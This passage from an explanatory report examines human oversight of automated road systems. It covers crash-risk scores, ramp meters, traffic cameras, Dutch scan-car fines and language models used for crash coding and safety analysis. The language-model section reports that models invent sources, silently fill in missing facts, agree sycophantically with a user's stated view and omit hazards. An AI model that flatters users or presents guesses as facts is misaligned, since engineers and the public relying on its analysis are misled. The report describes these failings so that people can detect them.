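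One possible remedy is to combine sources. In a follow-up, *Improving responses to stopped vehicle incidents*, Sharpe, Cornwell and colleagues (2022) interviewed staff from four road authorities about six imagined incidents. In one, a car's emergency call and two reports from the navigation app Waze together gave high confidence that there had been a crash on a rural road with no sensors. They suggest using such confidence levels to rank alerts, but note that more data could overload operators. Agreement between sources is weaker evidence when they aren't independent. Ten app reports may all come from drivers who passed the same car, and the car may have left since they saw it.

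Very few experiments have directly studied road operators. *Designing the Interaction With Intelligent Decision Support Systems in Control Rooms* (Mancuso, Tancredi and Presta, 2025) analysed 25 recent studies in depth. None took place in a road-traffic control room, and only 11 involved users in the evaluation. The review found that researchers often discuss trust but seldom measure it rigorously.

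### Warnings of a crash that hasn't happened

Real-time crash prediction estimates the risk of a crash on a stretch of road over the next few minutes or hour. A model compares current speeds, traffic flow and weather with the conditions before past crashes. For example, large speed differences between neighbouring lanes may raise the estimated risk.

An operator who reads the score as the probability of a crash can greatly overestimate the risk. Because crashes are rare, researchers often train these models on a selected sample, such as four ordinary periods for every period before a crash. The odds of a crash in that sample start at 1 to 4, so a score of 50 percent, or even odds, means that the conditions have multiplied the odds by four. If that stretch of road averages a crash in one hour out of 10,000, the actual probability is now about 4 in 10,000, or 0.04 percent.

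A fourfold increase may still justify lowering the speed limit for an hour, which disrupts traffic little and is easy to reverse, but it wouldn't justify closing a lane. The operator should find out what the score means before she acts on it, and she can check that the speed and weather data are current. A camera won't help much, because a road with a 0.04 percent chance of a crash looks the same as any other road.

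One crash-free hour after a high risk score proves little about the model, so the authority has to judge it on thousands of periods. These must include some in which staff recorded the score but took no action that might have prevented a crash. If crashes in those periods are no more common after high scores than after low ones, operators are changing speed limits needlessly.

### Ramp meters and traffic signals

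One widely used rule for ramp metering, ALINEA, adjusts the metering rate from the occupancy just downstream, which is the share of time that a vehicle is above the detector:

new rate = old rate + K × (target occupancy − measured occupancy)

Suppose the old rate is 900 vehicles an hour, the target is 18 percent, the detector measures 22 percent and K is 70. The new rate is 900 + 70 × (18 − 22) = 620 vehicles an hour. An operator can quickly check the direction of this change, because a crowded motorway should mean a lower rate, but she can't easily check whether 620 is better than 700.

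Adaptive traffic signals make similar adjustments at junctions. They count vehicles on each approach and change how long the lights stay green, sometimes every few seconds. Nobody can approve each change, so people supervise these systems by setting limits in advance and looking at the results.

Those results depend on what the software counts. Suppose a junction's signals repeat every 60 seconds and give pedestrians 10 seconds in which to start crossing. A pedestrian who arrives at random waits r²/(2C) seconds on average, where C is the cycle length and r is the time in each cycle when pedestrians can't start. That is 50²/120, or about 21 seconds. The software calculates that a 120-second cycle would save each driver 5 seconds. With the same 10 seconds for crossing, pedestrians would wait an average of 110²/240, or about 50 seconds.

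If 1,000 drivers and 200 pedestrians use the junction each hour, drivers save 5,000 seconds in total and pedestrians lose about 5,900. A dashboard that tracks only vehicle delay shows an improvement. Some pedestrians may also stop waiting and cross against the signal. An operator can find the problem by timing the pedestrian wait for a few cycles, and the authority can prevent it by setting a maximum wait that the software may not exceed.

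Newer signal controllers learn their own timings. In reinforcement learning, a program tries many sequences of green lights in a simulated street network and receives a score for each, usually based on queues or delay. Researchers have also given language models a written description of the queues at a junction and asked which approach should get the next green. The output may include a reason for the choice, but a sensible-sounding reason doesn't show that the choice was better than the alternatives.

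Most published tests of both methods use simulation. A simulator can give the controller the exact position of every vehicle, and it includes double-parked cars and people stepping into the road only if the programmer adds them. A 20 percent cut in simulated delay therefore shows that a controller outperformed the alternatives in that simulator, on traffic that may resemble its training data, but not how it would perform when a detector fails or a delivery van blocks a lane. An authority has to run the controller on the street to learn that, for example by alternating it with the existing signal plan week by week and measuring waits for everyone, including pedestrians and bus passengers. Separate safety equipment in the signal cabinet normally prevents conflicting green signals whatever the software recommends, so the more likely harm is a bad plan that runs unnoticed for months.

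### Failures that look normal on screen

A failed sensor can give the same reading as an empty road. If the ramp-metering detector in the example fails and sends a zero, the rule gives 900 + 70 × 18 = 2,160 vehicles an hour. The meter then releases traffic at its maximum rate, even if the motorway is jammed. The operator can check the reading against neighbouring detectors. If 3,000 vehicles an hour pass the detectors on either side and there is no exit between them, the zero is wrong. A broken pedestrian button causes a similar error at a crossing, because the software receives no signal that someone is waiting.

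A failed stopped-vehicle radar is harder to spot, because a working one also raises no alerts on a good day. The operator therefore needs to know how many alerts are normal. If a radar averages three alerts a day at random times, the probability of a day with none is e^(−3), or about 5 percent, and the probability of two such days in a row is about 0.25 percent. After two days without alerts, somebody should test the radar. A radar can also lose part of its view gradually. The regulator gives the example of growing vegetation, and has recommended that National Highways measure coverage over time, not just at installation.

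Stale data look normal because they were accurate when recorded. A frozen camera picture of a clear lane looks the same as a live one, so the operator should check the clock on the image or move the camera slightly. For sensor readings, she can check when they last updated and question any value that hasn't changed for several minutes. The faulty English speed cameras had a timing problem of this kind and missed rapid changes to the displayed limits, according to Primary Ignition's *Westall review finds 154 National Highways cameras in 22 police areas* (2026).

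A recommendation can also be one that would be correct at a different location. The software may attach one ramp's data to the next ramp, or show a camera on the opposite carriageway. The weaker students in Morar's ramp-metering experiment missed most such mismatches. Before acting, the operator should check that the road, direction and marker number on the alert match those on the camera. If the camera shows nothing, she should look at the other carriageway and the neighbouring cameras before clearing the warning.

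### When the system fails

National Highways recorded 306 outages on smart motorways in 2025, though some outages in its records affect no roadside equipment. About three-quarters of those on all lane running roads were power cuts. A single power cut can disable both the alert and the means of checking it. On 28 June 2025, a power cut on the M25 disabled the radar, queue detectors, signs, signals and cameras along about 1.3 km for more than 33 hours. On 2 April, operators across the country lost nearly all their cameras for three and a half hours. An operator who still receives alerts but has no cameras can't confirm them, so the control room needs a rule for handling them. Treating each live-lane alert as real until a patrol arrives is the cautious choice, but it is practical only if there are few false alerts.

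Highways News' *National Highways investigates Smart Motorway outage* describes another failure, in which a software fault stopped radar monitoring on parts of several motorways for about two hours. Operators couldn't set message signs or switch off red X signs that were already showing. National Highways added patrols and camera monitoring, and said it didn't believe anyone was hurt.

The company usually falls back on lower speed limits and extra patrols, but patrols don't replace the radar. A patrol that passes every 20 minutes takes 10 minutes on average to reach a stopped vehicle, while the radar sends an alert in about 16 seconds. The patrol will also miss most two-minute stops. A lower limit helps with these because it gives approaching drivers more time to stop, but if the signs have failed too, only people on the road can impose one. Advance warning of an outage therefore matters.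 National Highways has been moving equipment to metered electricity supplies, for which the network operator must announce planned cuts. The planned share of power outages rose from 29 percent in 2024 to 44 percent in 2025.

Ramp meters and adaptive signals have a simpler fallback, a fixed timing plan for that hour of the day. When a detector fails, the software should switch to this plan automatically and tell the operator, because a junction running on a fixed plan can look normal. Crash-risk warnings need no substitute, since staff can return to the ordinary rules for rain and queues.

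When a stopped-vehicle detection system comes back after an outage, the operator should check the whole affected stretch on camera. The radar follows a moving vehicle until it stops, so it may never raise an alert for one that stopped while the system was down.

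## Reviewing offences flagged by cameras

Someone reviewing a suspected phone offence usually has only the photographs, because the car has gone. She can't turn the camera and look again, as a control-room operator can when an alert seems doubtful. But nobody is in danger while she decides, and she can reject any image that leaves her unsure. Even so, Dutch municipalities end up cancelling about one in ten parking fines that start with a camera car, although a person approves each one under conditions in which review ought to work well.

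### From the roadside to the letterbox

The Queensland Department of Transport and Main Roads' *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2024) and the Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025) describe in unusual detail how the state handles images from its phone and seatbelt cameras. A camera takes a set of images of each passing vehicle. Software flags images that may show an offence and sends them to the company that supplies the cameras, and the system deletes the rest.

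An employee of the company then looks at each flagged image, which software has already cropped to hide irrelevant details and protect people's identities. If she sees no offence, the company deletes the image. Otherwise, it goes to the Queensland Revenue Office, which issues the fines, and two officials there review it. They also see the vehicle's registration details, the name of its registered operator and any seatbelt exemption on record. If they accept the case, a contractor prints and posts the notice. The recipient can look at the images and then pay, name another driver or contest the fine in court.

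How much a photograph can prove depends partly on the law. Queensland used to prohibit using a hand-held phone while driving, but a still image may not show whether a phone is in use. Since 2021 it has been an offence to have a phone in the hand or resting on the body, whether or not it is switched on. A reviewer therefore only has to decide whether the object is a phone or something else, such as a wallet. Seatbelts can be harder to judge because a dark belt may not show up against a dark shirt. The images also can't show that a driver has an exemption, so the driver has to point out the exemption if the official record is out of date.

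Deleting unflagged images protects the privacy of millions of people who did nothing wrong, but it also prevents anyone from later counting the offences the software missed. To measure these omission errors, an authority would have to set aside a sample of images before deletion and have people review them.

### Queensland's 2024 figures

The Queensland Audit Office published these counts for 2024:

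| Stage | Cases | Share passed on |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments by the software | 208.4 million | 1.3% |
| Review by the camera company | 2.7 million | 5.1% |
| Review by the revenue office | 137,000 | 83% |
| Fines issued | 114,000 | |

The software can assess the same photograph once for a phone offence and again for a seatbelt offence, so one car can account for two assessments. The fines include some that the state later withdrew.

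The company's reviewers rejected about 95 percent of what the software flagged, and the revenue office rejected another 17 percent of what reached it, so they clearly weren't just approving the software's output. Only about 4 percent of flags led to a fine, which means the software's precision was very low if the reviewers were right. This seems at least partly deliberate, as the auditors explain that the high number of company reviews lets people check more of the software's assessments while its accuracy improves. A low threshold for flagging takes up staff time, but a false flag here doesn't distract anyone from a driver in danger, as a false alert on a motorway can.

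A reviewer who rejects 19 images in 20 may also start rejecting out of habit, and so reject real offences too. That would be under-reliance, and it would be indistinguishable from careful review in these counts.

The counts also do not show how many fines were wrong, because very different error rates fit the published figures, as two hypothetical cases illustrate. Suppose the company's reviewers sent the revenue office 25,600 images that showed no offence, and the office caught 90 percent of them. It would have rejected about 23,000 cases, as it did, and about 2,600 of the 114,000 fines would be wrong, or 2 percent. Now suppose the company sent 46,000 such images and the office caught half. It would again have rejected 23,000, but 23,000 fines would be wrong, or 20 percent.

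The revenue office may also have rejected some cases in which the software was right, for example because the driver had an exemption, so its 23,000 rejections don't measure the company's mistakes either.

The number of missed offences is even less certain. The software discarded about 205.7 million assessments. If one in 10,000 of those contained a real offence, it missed about 20,600. Assuming all the fines were correct and reviewers rejected no real offences, the software would have flagged about 85 percent of real offences. If the rate were one in 100,000, it would have flagged about 98 percent.

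### What the auditors said about human review

The auditors counted human review among the measures that support the program's accuracy and fairness, and listed inadequate human involvement as one of its risks. They found that the transport department had not done a full ethical risk assessment, and concluded that it still had to assess whether its safeguards, including the review of potential offences, were complete and effective.

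The department checks every week that the software's results are consistent with human assessments, and meets the company every quarter to discuss its performance. But the weekly check can't reveal a mistake that the software and the reviewer both make. If the software identifies a grey wallet as a phone and the reviewer agrees, the check won't detect the error.

The audit doesn't fill this gap. It used interviews, documents and data analysis, and did not cover whether the system itself was ethical. It presents the counts in the table as accuracy statistics for the program, but they measure volume, and the audit gives no error rate for the software or the reviewers.

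Queensland Parliament's *Question on Notice No. 81* (2025) records that a member of the state parliament had asked for such rates seven months earlier. He wanted the false positives and false negatives in the supplier's tests, and the share of fines that drivers contest successfully. The transport minister gave no figures. He replied that his department no longer held or could share the procedures for seatbelt enforcement, and referred the matter to the Treasurer, who oversees the revenue office. That answer is reasonable for the officials' rules for judging images, but less convincing for the software, since the transport department holds the contract with the supplier and runs the weekly accuracy checks.

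The department accepted the auditors' recommendations. It pointed out that the cameras, like the government chatbot covered by the same audit, were in use before the state introduced its AI policy in September 2024. It promised to complete an ethical risk assessment of both by the end of 2025.

### Why Dutch reviewers approve wrong parking fines

At least 40 Dutch municipalities use scan cars, which drive past parked cars and photograph them. Software reads each number plate and looks it up in a national register of parking payments and permits. If it finds no payment or permit, the photographs normally go to a person, who decides whether to issue a fine. One supplier says a scan car can check 1,200 vehicles an hour.

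The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) surveyed nine of these municipalities for its study *Inzet van scanauto's voor parkeerhandhaving* (April 2026). It estimates that scan cars make 250 to 375 million scans a year, which lead to 3 to 5 million fines, and that more than 10 percent of the fines are unjustified. The number of fines is a rough estimate because the authority extrapolated from the surveyed municipalities to the 40 largest by population.

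Four of the nine municipalities review cases entirely on screen. Three send an officer to the car if the reviewer is unsure, and two always send one. An appendix to the study classifies them differently, with five reviewing on screen and four sending an officer in unclear cases. Reviewers at a screen see several photographs and the number that the software read from the plate. They often also see the make and colour of the car registered under that number, and its history of parking or fines. Their employers set no time limit, but the study cites a report by the Amsterdam broadcaster AT5 that reviewers judge dozens of images a minute, which leaves three seconds or less for each.

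More time would not prevent many of these errors, because the fact that matters isn't on the screen. A still image taken from a moving car may not show that a driver is unloading boxes or waiting for a passenger. It may also miss a disabled parking card behind the windscreen, and the card isn't normally registered under the number plate, because it belongs to a person rather than a car. An officer on foot can walk around the car and check, but a driver who was unloading may have finished by the time she arrives.

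Other errors come from the data. If the software misreads a dented plate, the fine goes to the wrong person. The reviewer can notice this if, for example, the photograph shows a red Volvo and the register lists a blue Fiat. But if the payment system was down when the driver paid, the photograph and the register both look normal. Some parking companies can therefore repeat the search for a payment at night, when the records should be complete.

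One driver told the municipality about a new number plate, but the municipality failed to save the change properly. The driver got nine wrongful fines in a short time, and then a wheel clamp. If the reviewer could see the earlier fines, they might have suspected a mistake in the records or assumed that the driver never pays. Five of the nine municipalities have an automatic limit or warning for repeated fines, such as a maximum of one fine a day or an alert at the third fine. The others rely on staff to use their judgement or on drivers to complain.

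The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests that automation bias may worsen the problem, because reviewers who trust the software may not notice how little information they have. This is plausible, but the study doesn't test it. A reviewer who can't send an officer or search other records isn't neglecting an available check, so in many of these cases the municipality is over-relying on the software more than the reviewer is.

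The authority recommends sending officers to the car more often. It doesn't compare error rates between municipalities that do this and those that don't, so its study can't show how many wrongful fines this would prevent. The authority also concludes that scan cars have sharply raised the share of fines that are wrong, but this isn't well supported, because it says in an earlier chapter that the data are too incomplete for a comparison with enforcement without scan cars.

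### Why appeals undercount errors

The Dutch figure of 10 percent comes from objections. The authority estimates that drivers file 500,000 to 750,000 objections a year and that municipalities uphold 300,000 to 450,000 of them. The upheld objections make up about 60 percent of all objections and 10 percent of all fines.

Press accounts of these results have been confusing. DutchNews' *Technology gets parking fines wrong in one in 10 cases* (2026) writes that just 40 to 62 percent of motorists "stay the course" and get their fine annulled. This range probably describes how often objections succeed in different municipalities, which would fit the national figure of 60 percent. It could be misread as the share of all fined drivers who win, but the study estimates that only about one in six objects. The range also doesn't show how many fines are wrong, because drivers with a good case are more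 likely to object. The headline is incomplete in attributing the errors to technology, since a person approved each fine.

Many drivers who are wrongly fined never object. When the authority surveyed the nine municipalities in January 2025, none mentioned the scan car in its notices, and most didn't tell drivers that they could ask for the photographs. Payment was due within 14 to 30 days where the study gives a deadline, and seven municipalities required drivers to pay even if they objected. The fine is at most about €79 plus the unpaid parking charge, so some people probably decide that paying is less trouble. A member of the lower house of the Dutch parliament asked ministers whether they shared the concern that citizens often have to prove a fine wrong when the government made the mistake (Tweede Kamer, 2026).

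The size of the undercount depends on how many wrongly fined drivers object and win:

wrong fines = upheld objections ÷ share of wrongly fined drivers who object and win

Suppose municipalities issue 100 fines and uphold objections to 10. If two-thirds of wrongly fined drivers object and win, 15 of the fines were wrong. If only a third do, 30 were wrong.

In an example the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens based on averages from its survey, a thousand scans lead to 11 fines, 2 objections and 1 cancelled fine. The authority assumes that one more driver was wrongly fined but didn't object, which would make 2 of the 11 fines wrong, or 18 percent. The study gives 15 percent, which fits its separate estimate of one fine per 75 scans. Both percentages depend on the assumption about the driver who didn't object, and nobody has counted how many such drivers there are.

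Two errors in every 1,000 scans is a rate of only 0.2 percent, which can look almost perfect, as the error rate per check did for motorway alerts. At 370 million scans a year, it comes to about 740,000 wrongful fines.

Some cancelled fines make the error rate look higher than it is. The counts from a few municipalities include fines cancelled for reasons other than a successful objection, and an official may cancel a correct fine out of leniency. The authority expects the undercount of errors to be larger than this overcount, which seems likely. To check, a municipality would have to investigate a random sample of uncontested fines, as the authority suggests.

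An appeal also depends on the evidence that the person deciding it sees. Six of the nine municipalities outsource both the parking checks and the handling of objections, sometimes to the same company. Someone who looks at the same photographs again may well make the same mistake, unless the driver sends something new, such as a receipt or a copy of a disabled parking card. A driver accused of using a phone may have nothing to send, and may not remember what he was holding by the time the notice arrives.

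Appeals are still a good way to find out what kinds of errors a system makes. Twenty objections about disabled parking cards in one month point to a problem that a municipality can fix. But according to the study, some errors continued unchanged for several years while drivers kept objecting. Appeals also don't reveal missed offences, because drivers only appeal fines they receive.

### Where review failed in four other cases

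Wrong penalties in New York, Athens, Queensland and England had different causes, and only some were visible in the image:

| Case | What was wrong | Could the image show it? |
|---|---|---|
| New York, bus-lane cameras | Some ticketed cars were legally parked | Only together with the parking rules for that spot |
| Athens, 2026 | Cameras flagged missing seatbelts on empty seats | Yes, if it was clear enough |
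| Queensland, 2023 | The state wrongly doubled penalties | No |
| England, disclosed in December 2025 | Cameras enforced a different limit from the one on the sign | Not without a record of the sign |

The Athens error is the one an image reviewer should have caught, because checking whether a seat is empty doesn't require traffic records. If the photograph was too dark to show the seat, it couldn't prove that an unbelted passenger was sitting there, and the reviewer should have rejected it.

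New York's bus-mounted cameras produced about 3,800 wrong tickets. Even a clear photograph of a car at the kerb may not show whether the car is allowed to be there at that hour. If the system has the wrong rule for a street, it will repeatedly flag legally parked cars, and a reviewer who checks only the car's position and number plate will approve every ticket. The reviewer also needs the parking rules for that block, preferably from a source other than the software that flagged the car.

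Queensland mistakenly gave 1,842 people double penalties. The error was in how the state applied its penalty rules after the image check, so it could have happened even if reviewers had correctly identified an offence in every photograph. A third or fourth reviewer would not have caught it. Someone needed to take a few finished notices and work out from the law what the penalty should have been.

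The roughly 2,650 wrongful speeding tickets in England, mentioned earlier, came from cameras that lagged behind changes in the limit on the overhead signs. A reviewer who compared each speed with the camera's recorded limit would have found an offence every time, because that limit was wrong.

Errors in rules and records also tend to affect many people at once, whereas a reviewer who mistakes a wallet for a phone harms one driver. A wrong parking rule, or a delay between a sign changing and the camera registering it, harms everyone it applies to until somebody notices. Each case looks sound on its own, so these errors are easier to spot in the totals, for example as a cluster of tickets at one kerb or a jump in fines just after a limit changes.

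### Whether the cameras make roads safer

An authority with a good appeal process might accept some wrongful fines if its cameras prevented many deaths. By May 2024, Queensland had not shown that its phone and seatbelt cameras did so. The Queensland Department of Transport and Main Roads had been advised in 2022 to report these cameras' results regularly, but the assessment found that it had published nothing specific to them. The last evaluation of its wider camera program covered 2018–2019, before these cameras existed. The department expected a review of the state's road safety strategy during 2024 but had not confirmed to what extent it would cover the cameras. As mentioned earlier, Victoria's auditors also could not tell whether that state's cameras had prevented deaths.

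The cameras may well reduce phone use, since drivers who expect a fine have a reason to put their phones away, but the number of fines can't show whether they do. A fall in fines could mean that drivers behave better, that reviewers have become stricter about evidence, or that the cameras have moved to quieter roads. The share of passing drivers who hold a phone would be a better measure, as long as the software and the review rules stay the same and the cameras cover comparable roads.

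Queensland chooses camera sites from crash data, so a later fall in crashes at those sites could be regression to the mean rather than an effect of the cameras. The evaluation would have to include similar sites with equally bad crash records and no camera to tell the two apart.

Dutch municipalities, by contrast, use scan cars to get more drivers to pay for parking, which is meant to keep some traffic out of town centres. They can weigh wrongful fines against quieter streets and more drivers paying, but the study gives no evidence that scan cars prevent crashes.

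## Using language models for road safety analysis and drafting

A language model's reply is harder to check than a camera image, because an image reviewer answers only one question about each image. The reply to an engineer may run to two pages and contain a crash count, a clause number, a calculation and a recommendation, each of which needs a different check. A wrong figure is also hard to spot among right ones, because the model writes guesses as fluently as facts.

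### What an engineer can look up

Engineers and researchers have tried language models on six main kinds of work:

| Task | What someone can check | What rests on judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising a crash report | Each statement, against the report | Which details matter |
| Classifying crashes | The category, against the report and coding manual | Which of several causes was the main one |
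| Predicting crash outcomes | Many predictions together, against recorded outcomes | Whether to act on one of them |
| Auditing designs or street images | Visible features, against drawings or the road | Which hazards are missing and how serious they are |
| Answering questions on standards | The clause and the arithmetic | Whether the clause suits the site |
| Drafting reports, plans and rules | Figures and references | Whether the measures are adequate |

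The checks in the middle column mostly find false statements. To find what a summary left out, the engineer has to read the original report, which she was hoping to avoid.

### Turning crash reports into data

Police officers write a short account of each crash, and staff convert it into codes for a database. In *Benchmarking Frontier Large Language Models Against Official Crash Database Coding*, Bharati, Khatri and Bharati (2026) gave six models 4,194 accounts of fatal crashes in Arkansas. The models were GPT-5.5 in its High and Instant versions, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model coded six attributes, such as crash type and lighting. The researchers told the models to use only what the account stated or strongly supported, and otherwise to enter "unknown".

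The best model, GPT-5.5 High, matched the official database on 38.5 percent of the codes. A simple keyword search matched 57.1 percent, and always entering the most common code matched 76.5 percent. On Cohen's kappa, which discounts matches expected by chance, GPT-5.5 High scored 0.275 and the keyword search scored 0.264.

These scores make the models look worse than they were. The accounts average 35 words, and many probably don't mention the lighting. All six models entered "unknown" for lighting in 99.5 percent of crashes, and nearly all of those answers counted as mismatches. When the models did enter a code, it matched the database 88 to 95 percent of the time. Always entering "no" for work zones scores 97.9 percent but misses all of the roughly 88 work-zone crashes.

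An "unknown" is also safer than a guess for people who use the data later. Someone can look up the missing fact in the full report, whereas a guess would look like any other entry. The models may have answered "unknown" too often, though, and Bharati and colleagues did not check which accounts contained the answer.

Some of the committed answers could mislead an engineer. GPT-5.5 High coded 18 percent of angle crashes as head-on, which could make a junction with a right-angle crash problem appear to have a head-on one. Comparing models can help find such errors. When all six models entered the same crash type, their answer matched the database about 96 percent of the time, so an agency could have staff read the accounts on which the models differ. In the other 4 percent, either the models or the database may be wrong.

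Each model processed each account once, in files covering a whole year, so the study can't show how much the codes would vary between runs. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer models, but there seem to be no published results for them on this task. A newer chatbot may not be the best choice anyway. *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026) cites a Kentucky study of secondary crashes, which result from an earlier crash. A model trained specifically to identify them did better than general language models, at a fraction of the cost.

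### SafeTraffic Copilot

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University trained a language model to predict crash outcomes and published it as SafeTraffic Copilot in *Nature Communications* in 2025. *Towards Reliable and Interpretable Traffic Crash Pattern Prediction and Safety Interventions* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version called TrafficSafe. The researchers rewrote the records of 58,903 crashes from Washington State and Illinois in 2022 as text of about 400 words each, adding road details from satellite images. They trained two sizes of Llama 3.1, an openly available model, to choose from fixed labels for the number of people injured, the severity and the crash type. They kept 15 percent of the crashes for the final test.

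| Accuracy on test crashes | Best language model | Best conventional model |
|---|---|---|
| Number injured, Washington | 63.0% | 56.6% |
| Number injured, Illinois | 53.4% | 46.2% |
| Severity, Washington | 64.8% | 62.8% |
| Severity, Illinois | 57.8% | 45.4% |
| Crash type, Washington | 76.0% | 74.0% |
| Crash type, Illinois | 72.7% | 67.8% |

The language model was better on every task, but by much less than the reported 42 percent average improvement might suggest. That figure is for F1, a score that combines precision and sensitivity. For crash type in Washington, the language model had an F1 of 0.759 and a random forest, a conventional model, had 0.274, although their accuracy differed by only two points. A model with 74 percent accuracy can't have an F1 below about 0.63 if the score weights each crash type by its number of crashes. The random forest's score must therefore give rare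 types more weight than their share of crashes. If the researchers averaged the language model's score differently, the two scores aren't comparable.

The system also can't forecast where crashes will happen, because its input describes a crash that has already occurred, including the vehicles' movements, the driver's blood alcohol and the airbag status. The Brighter Side of News' *Groundbreaking new AI can help prevent car crashes before they happen* has a misleading title, though it describes the inputs correctly. It reports that the journal version used more than 66,000 crashes and improved F1 by 33 to 46 percent.

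The system gives each prediction a confidence score, which is the probability the model assigns to the label it chose. In Illinois, when the system predicted a fatal crash with confidence above 60 percent, it was right 97.6 percent of the time. This is a precision figure, so it doesn't show how many of the fatal crashes the model found.

Zhao and colleagues also report that accuracy exceeded 70 percent when confidence was above 60 percent. That doesn't show that the model is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If every prediction in that group had 90 percent confidence and just over 70 percent were right, the model would be badly overconfident. A proper check compares confidence with accuracy within narrow confidence bands, such as 60 to 70 percent. The researchers say the confidence scores for fatal and serious crashes tend to be lower than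 the actual precision, which would make those scores conservative.

The smaller model's average F1 fell from 0.61 in Illinois, where it was trained, to 0.54 in North Carolina and 0.52 in Maine. An agency elsewhere would have to recheck the confidence scores on its own crash data.

The system also divides each confidence score among the facts in the text, using the same theory as SHAP. Alcohol accounted for about a quarter of the total for serious and fatal crashes, and work zones mattered much more when the driver had been drinking. Zhao and colleagues suggest mandatory alcohol tests in work zones, but as with SHAP values, one can't tell from the scores how many crashes the tests would prevent.

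### Questions about standards and calculations

*TRIP-Evaluate* (Gong, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 837 multiple-choice questions about transport, including regulations, signal timing and road design. A preview version of Gemini 3 Flash got 88.8 percent right. On the text questions, that model, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss models all scored above 85 percent. Planning and design questions were consistently harder than questions about everyday travel.

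Calculation was the main weakness on text questions. The paper reports 45.6 percent accuracy on calculation questions, compared with 25 percent for guessing. That figure can't apply to the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, which got about 94 questions wrong in total. Even if all of those were among the 255 calculation questions, it got about 63 percent of them right. The test also required single-letter answers, which may have hurt models that need to write out their working.

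A language model can show its working and still give a wrong answer. Gong and colleagues describe answers that look rigorous but skip a unit conversion or an intermediate quantity. They recommend connecting models to calculators or other tools for engineering review.

A multiple-choice test can't show whether a model would invent a clause, because the right answer is always among the options. It also can't show whether the model would ask for a missing site measurement. The questions seem to follow Chinese rules, so a high score is limited evidence of how well a model would work with another country's design manual. The tests included Claude Sonnet 4.6 but not the models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released since, which may well calculate better.

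### Auditing streets from pictures

Road audits depend on distances, such as how far a pole stands from the traffic lane, and models seem to be poor at judging them. *From Cloud to Edge* (2026) summarises the V-RoAst test, in which models rated road features under the International Road Assessment Programme's standard. The models could handle categories they had not seen before but were weak at spatial reasoning. In TRIP-Evaluate, most models did worse on images than on text, and all of them scored about 30 to 58 percentage points lower on questions about three-dimensional scans.

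Wang and Roberts (2025), in *Holistically Identifying Road Complexity and Relating it to Fatal Crashes*, got a more favourable result with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. It rated the complexity of 10,407 road images from 0 to 10. A second model, trained on those ratings and the road data, raised the accuracy of predicting whether an area had a low, medium or high crash density from 88.0 to 90.5 percent. GPT-4o's ratings were more useful for this than those of paid online workers.

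This is weak evidence that GPT-4o can audit a road, because the test did not require it to find hazards. The images were also taken every 20 metres from 500 video clips, so the model could have done well by recognising the street if images from the same clip were in both the training and test data. *Multi-modal Rail Crossing Safety Analysis* (2026) comes closer to an audit, using street images and incident records to assess rail crossings, but it claims only that models show potential for identifying safety factors.

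### How plausible answers go wrong

Language models can invent sources. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes lawyers who submitted a court brief citing six cases that did not exist. An engineer can catch an invented manual clause by looking it up, but wrong figures are harder to notice. Bharati and colleagues cite tests in which models gave plausible but incorrect locations, durations and counts for public transport incidents.

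A model may also fill in a missing fact without mentioning it. If an engineer doesn't give the traffic speed, the model may use the speed limit, and the calculation will look complete. *Mask- and Coverage-Aware Traffic-State Assessment Under Sparse Probe-Vehicle Sensing* recommends that models only organise the evidence they receive and point out gaps. It also cites experiments in which asking models to correct themselves without new information did not improve their reasoning and sometimes made it worse, so asking a model "Are you sure?" is a poor check.

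Another problem is sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with the user. An engineer who writes "I think a zebra crossing is fine here" may get reasons why it is fine. To test for this, she can give the same facts in two new conversations, stating her view in one and the opposite view in the other. If the recommendation changes with the stated view, it isn't independent support for either.

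Models can leave out a hazard because the question was about something else. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, wrote 64 radiology cases that each described a lung nodule and an unrelated, dangerous finding. When asked for all significant findings, four models mentioned the dangerous one almost every time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o mentioned the dangerous finding in 8 percent of cases, GPT-4o mini in 9 percent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48 percent and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53 percent.

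The effect was weaker in 36 driving scenarios, where the hazards were more obvious, and one leading model in a wider group of seven was largely unaffected. The cases were artificial, and nobody seems to have repeated the test with road designs. An easy remedy worked in a test of 24 scenarios, where a separate model given an open-ended instruction recovered every omitted finding. An engineer who has asked about signal timing can ask in a new conversation what else could injure someone at the junction.

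### When the first draft sets the agenda

An engineer who starts from an AI-generated list of hazards may search less for other hazards herself. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) gives four reasons. The list suggests what kinds of hazard to think about, and checking it leaves less time to look for others. She may doubt a hazard that the AI didn't list. Her manager may also allow less time because the first draft took minutes.

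Siddique considers a hypothetical engineer who finds 85 percent of hazards working alone and an AI that finds 65 percent. Without any of these effects, the engineer would also find 85 percent of the hazards that the AI missed. Siddique multiplies this by 0.8, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.6 for the four effects, which leaves the engineer finding less than 9 percent of them. Together, the engineer and the AI find 65 + 35 × 0.086, or about 68 percent of all hazards, which is fewer than the engineer would find alone. Siddique estimates that they would find 90 percent if the engineer made her own list first and then asked the AI for additions.

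Siddique acknowledges that all of these numbers are assumptions. On those assumptions, making a list first helps only if the engineer keeps enough time to do it properly. The calculation for the engineer who makes a list first leaves out the time cut, although Siddique says it can apply there too. If her ability falls by the same 40 percent, the result drops from 90 to 67 percent, slightly below the 68 percent for starting with the AI. If neither engineer loses time, the figures are 90 and 70 percent.

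Another option, in which people and the AI work separately and then combine their lists, scores 88 percent in the paper. That figure is calculated for three engineers, while the 68 percent is calculated for one. With one engineer, the same formula gives 84 percent.

Some experimental evidence supports this. Siddique cites an experiment with 758 consultants in which AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. Ibrahim and colleagues cite randomised experiments in which people who wrote with AI produced less varied ideas, even after they stopped using it. None of these experiments tested safety engineers looking for hazards. Morar's ramp-metering experiment found that answering before seeing the computer's suggestion had no effect, but the students chose among three options, whereas a list of hazards has no fixed length.

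### A question about a pedestrian crossing

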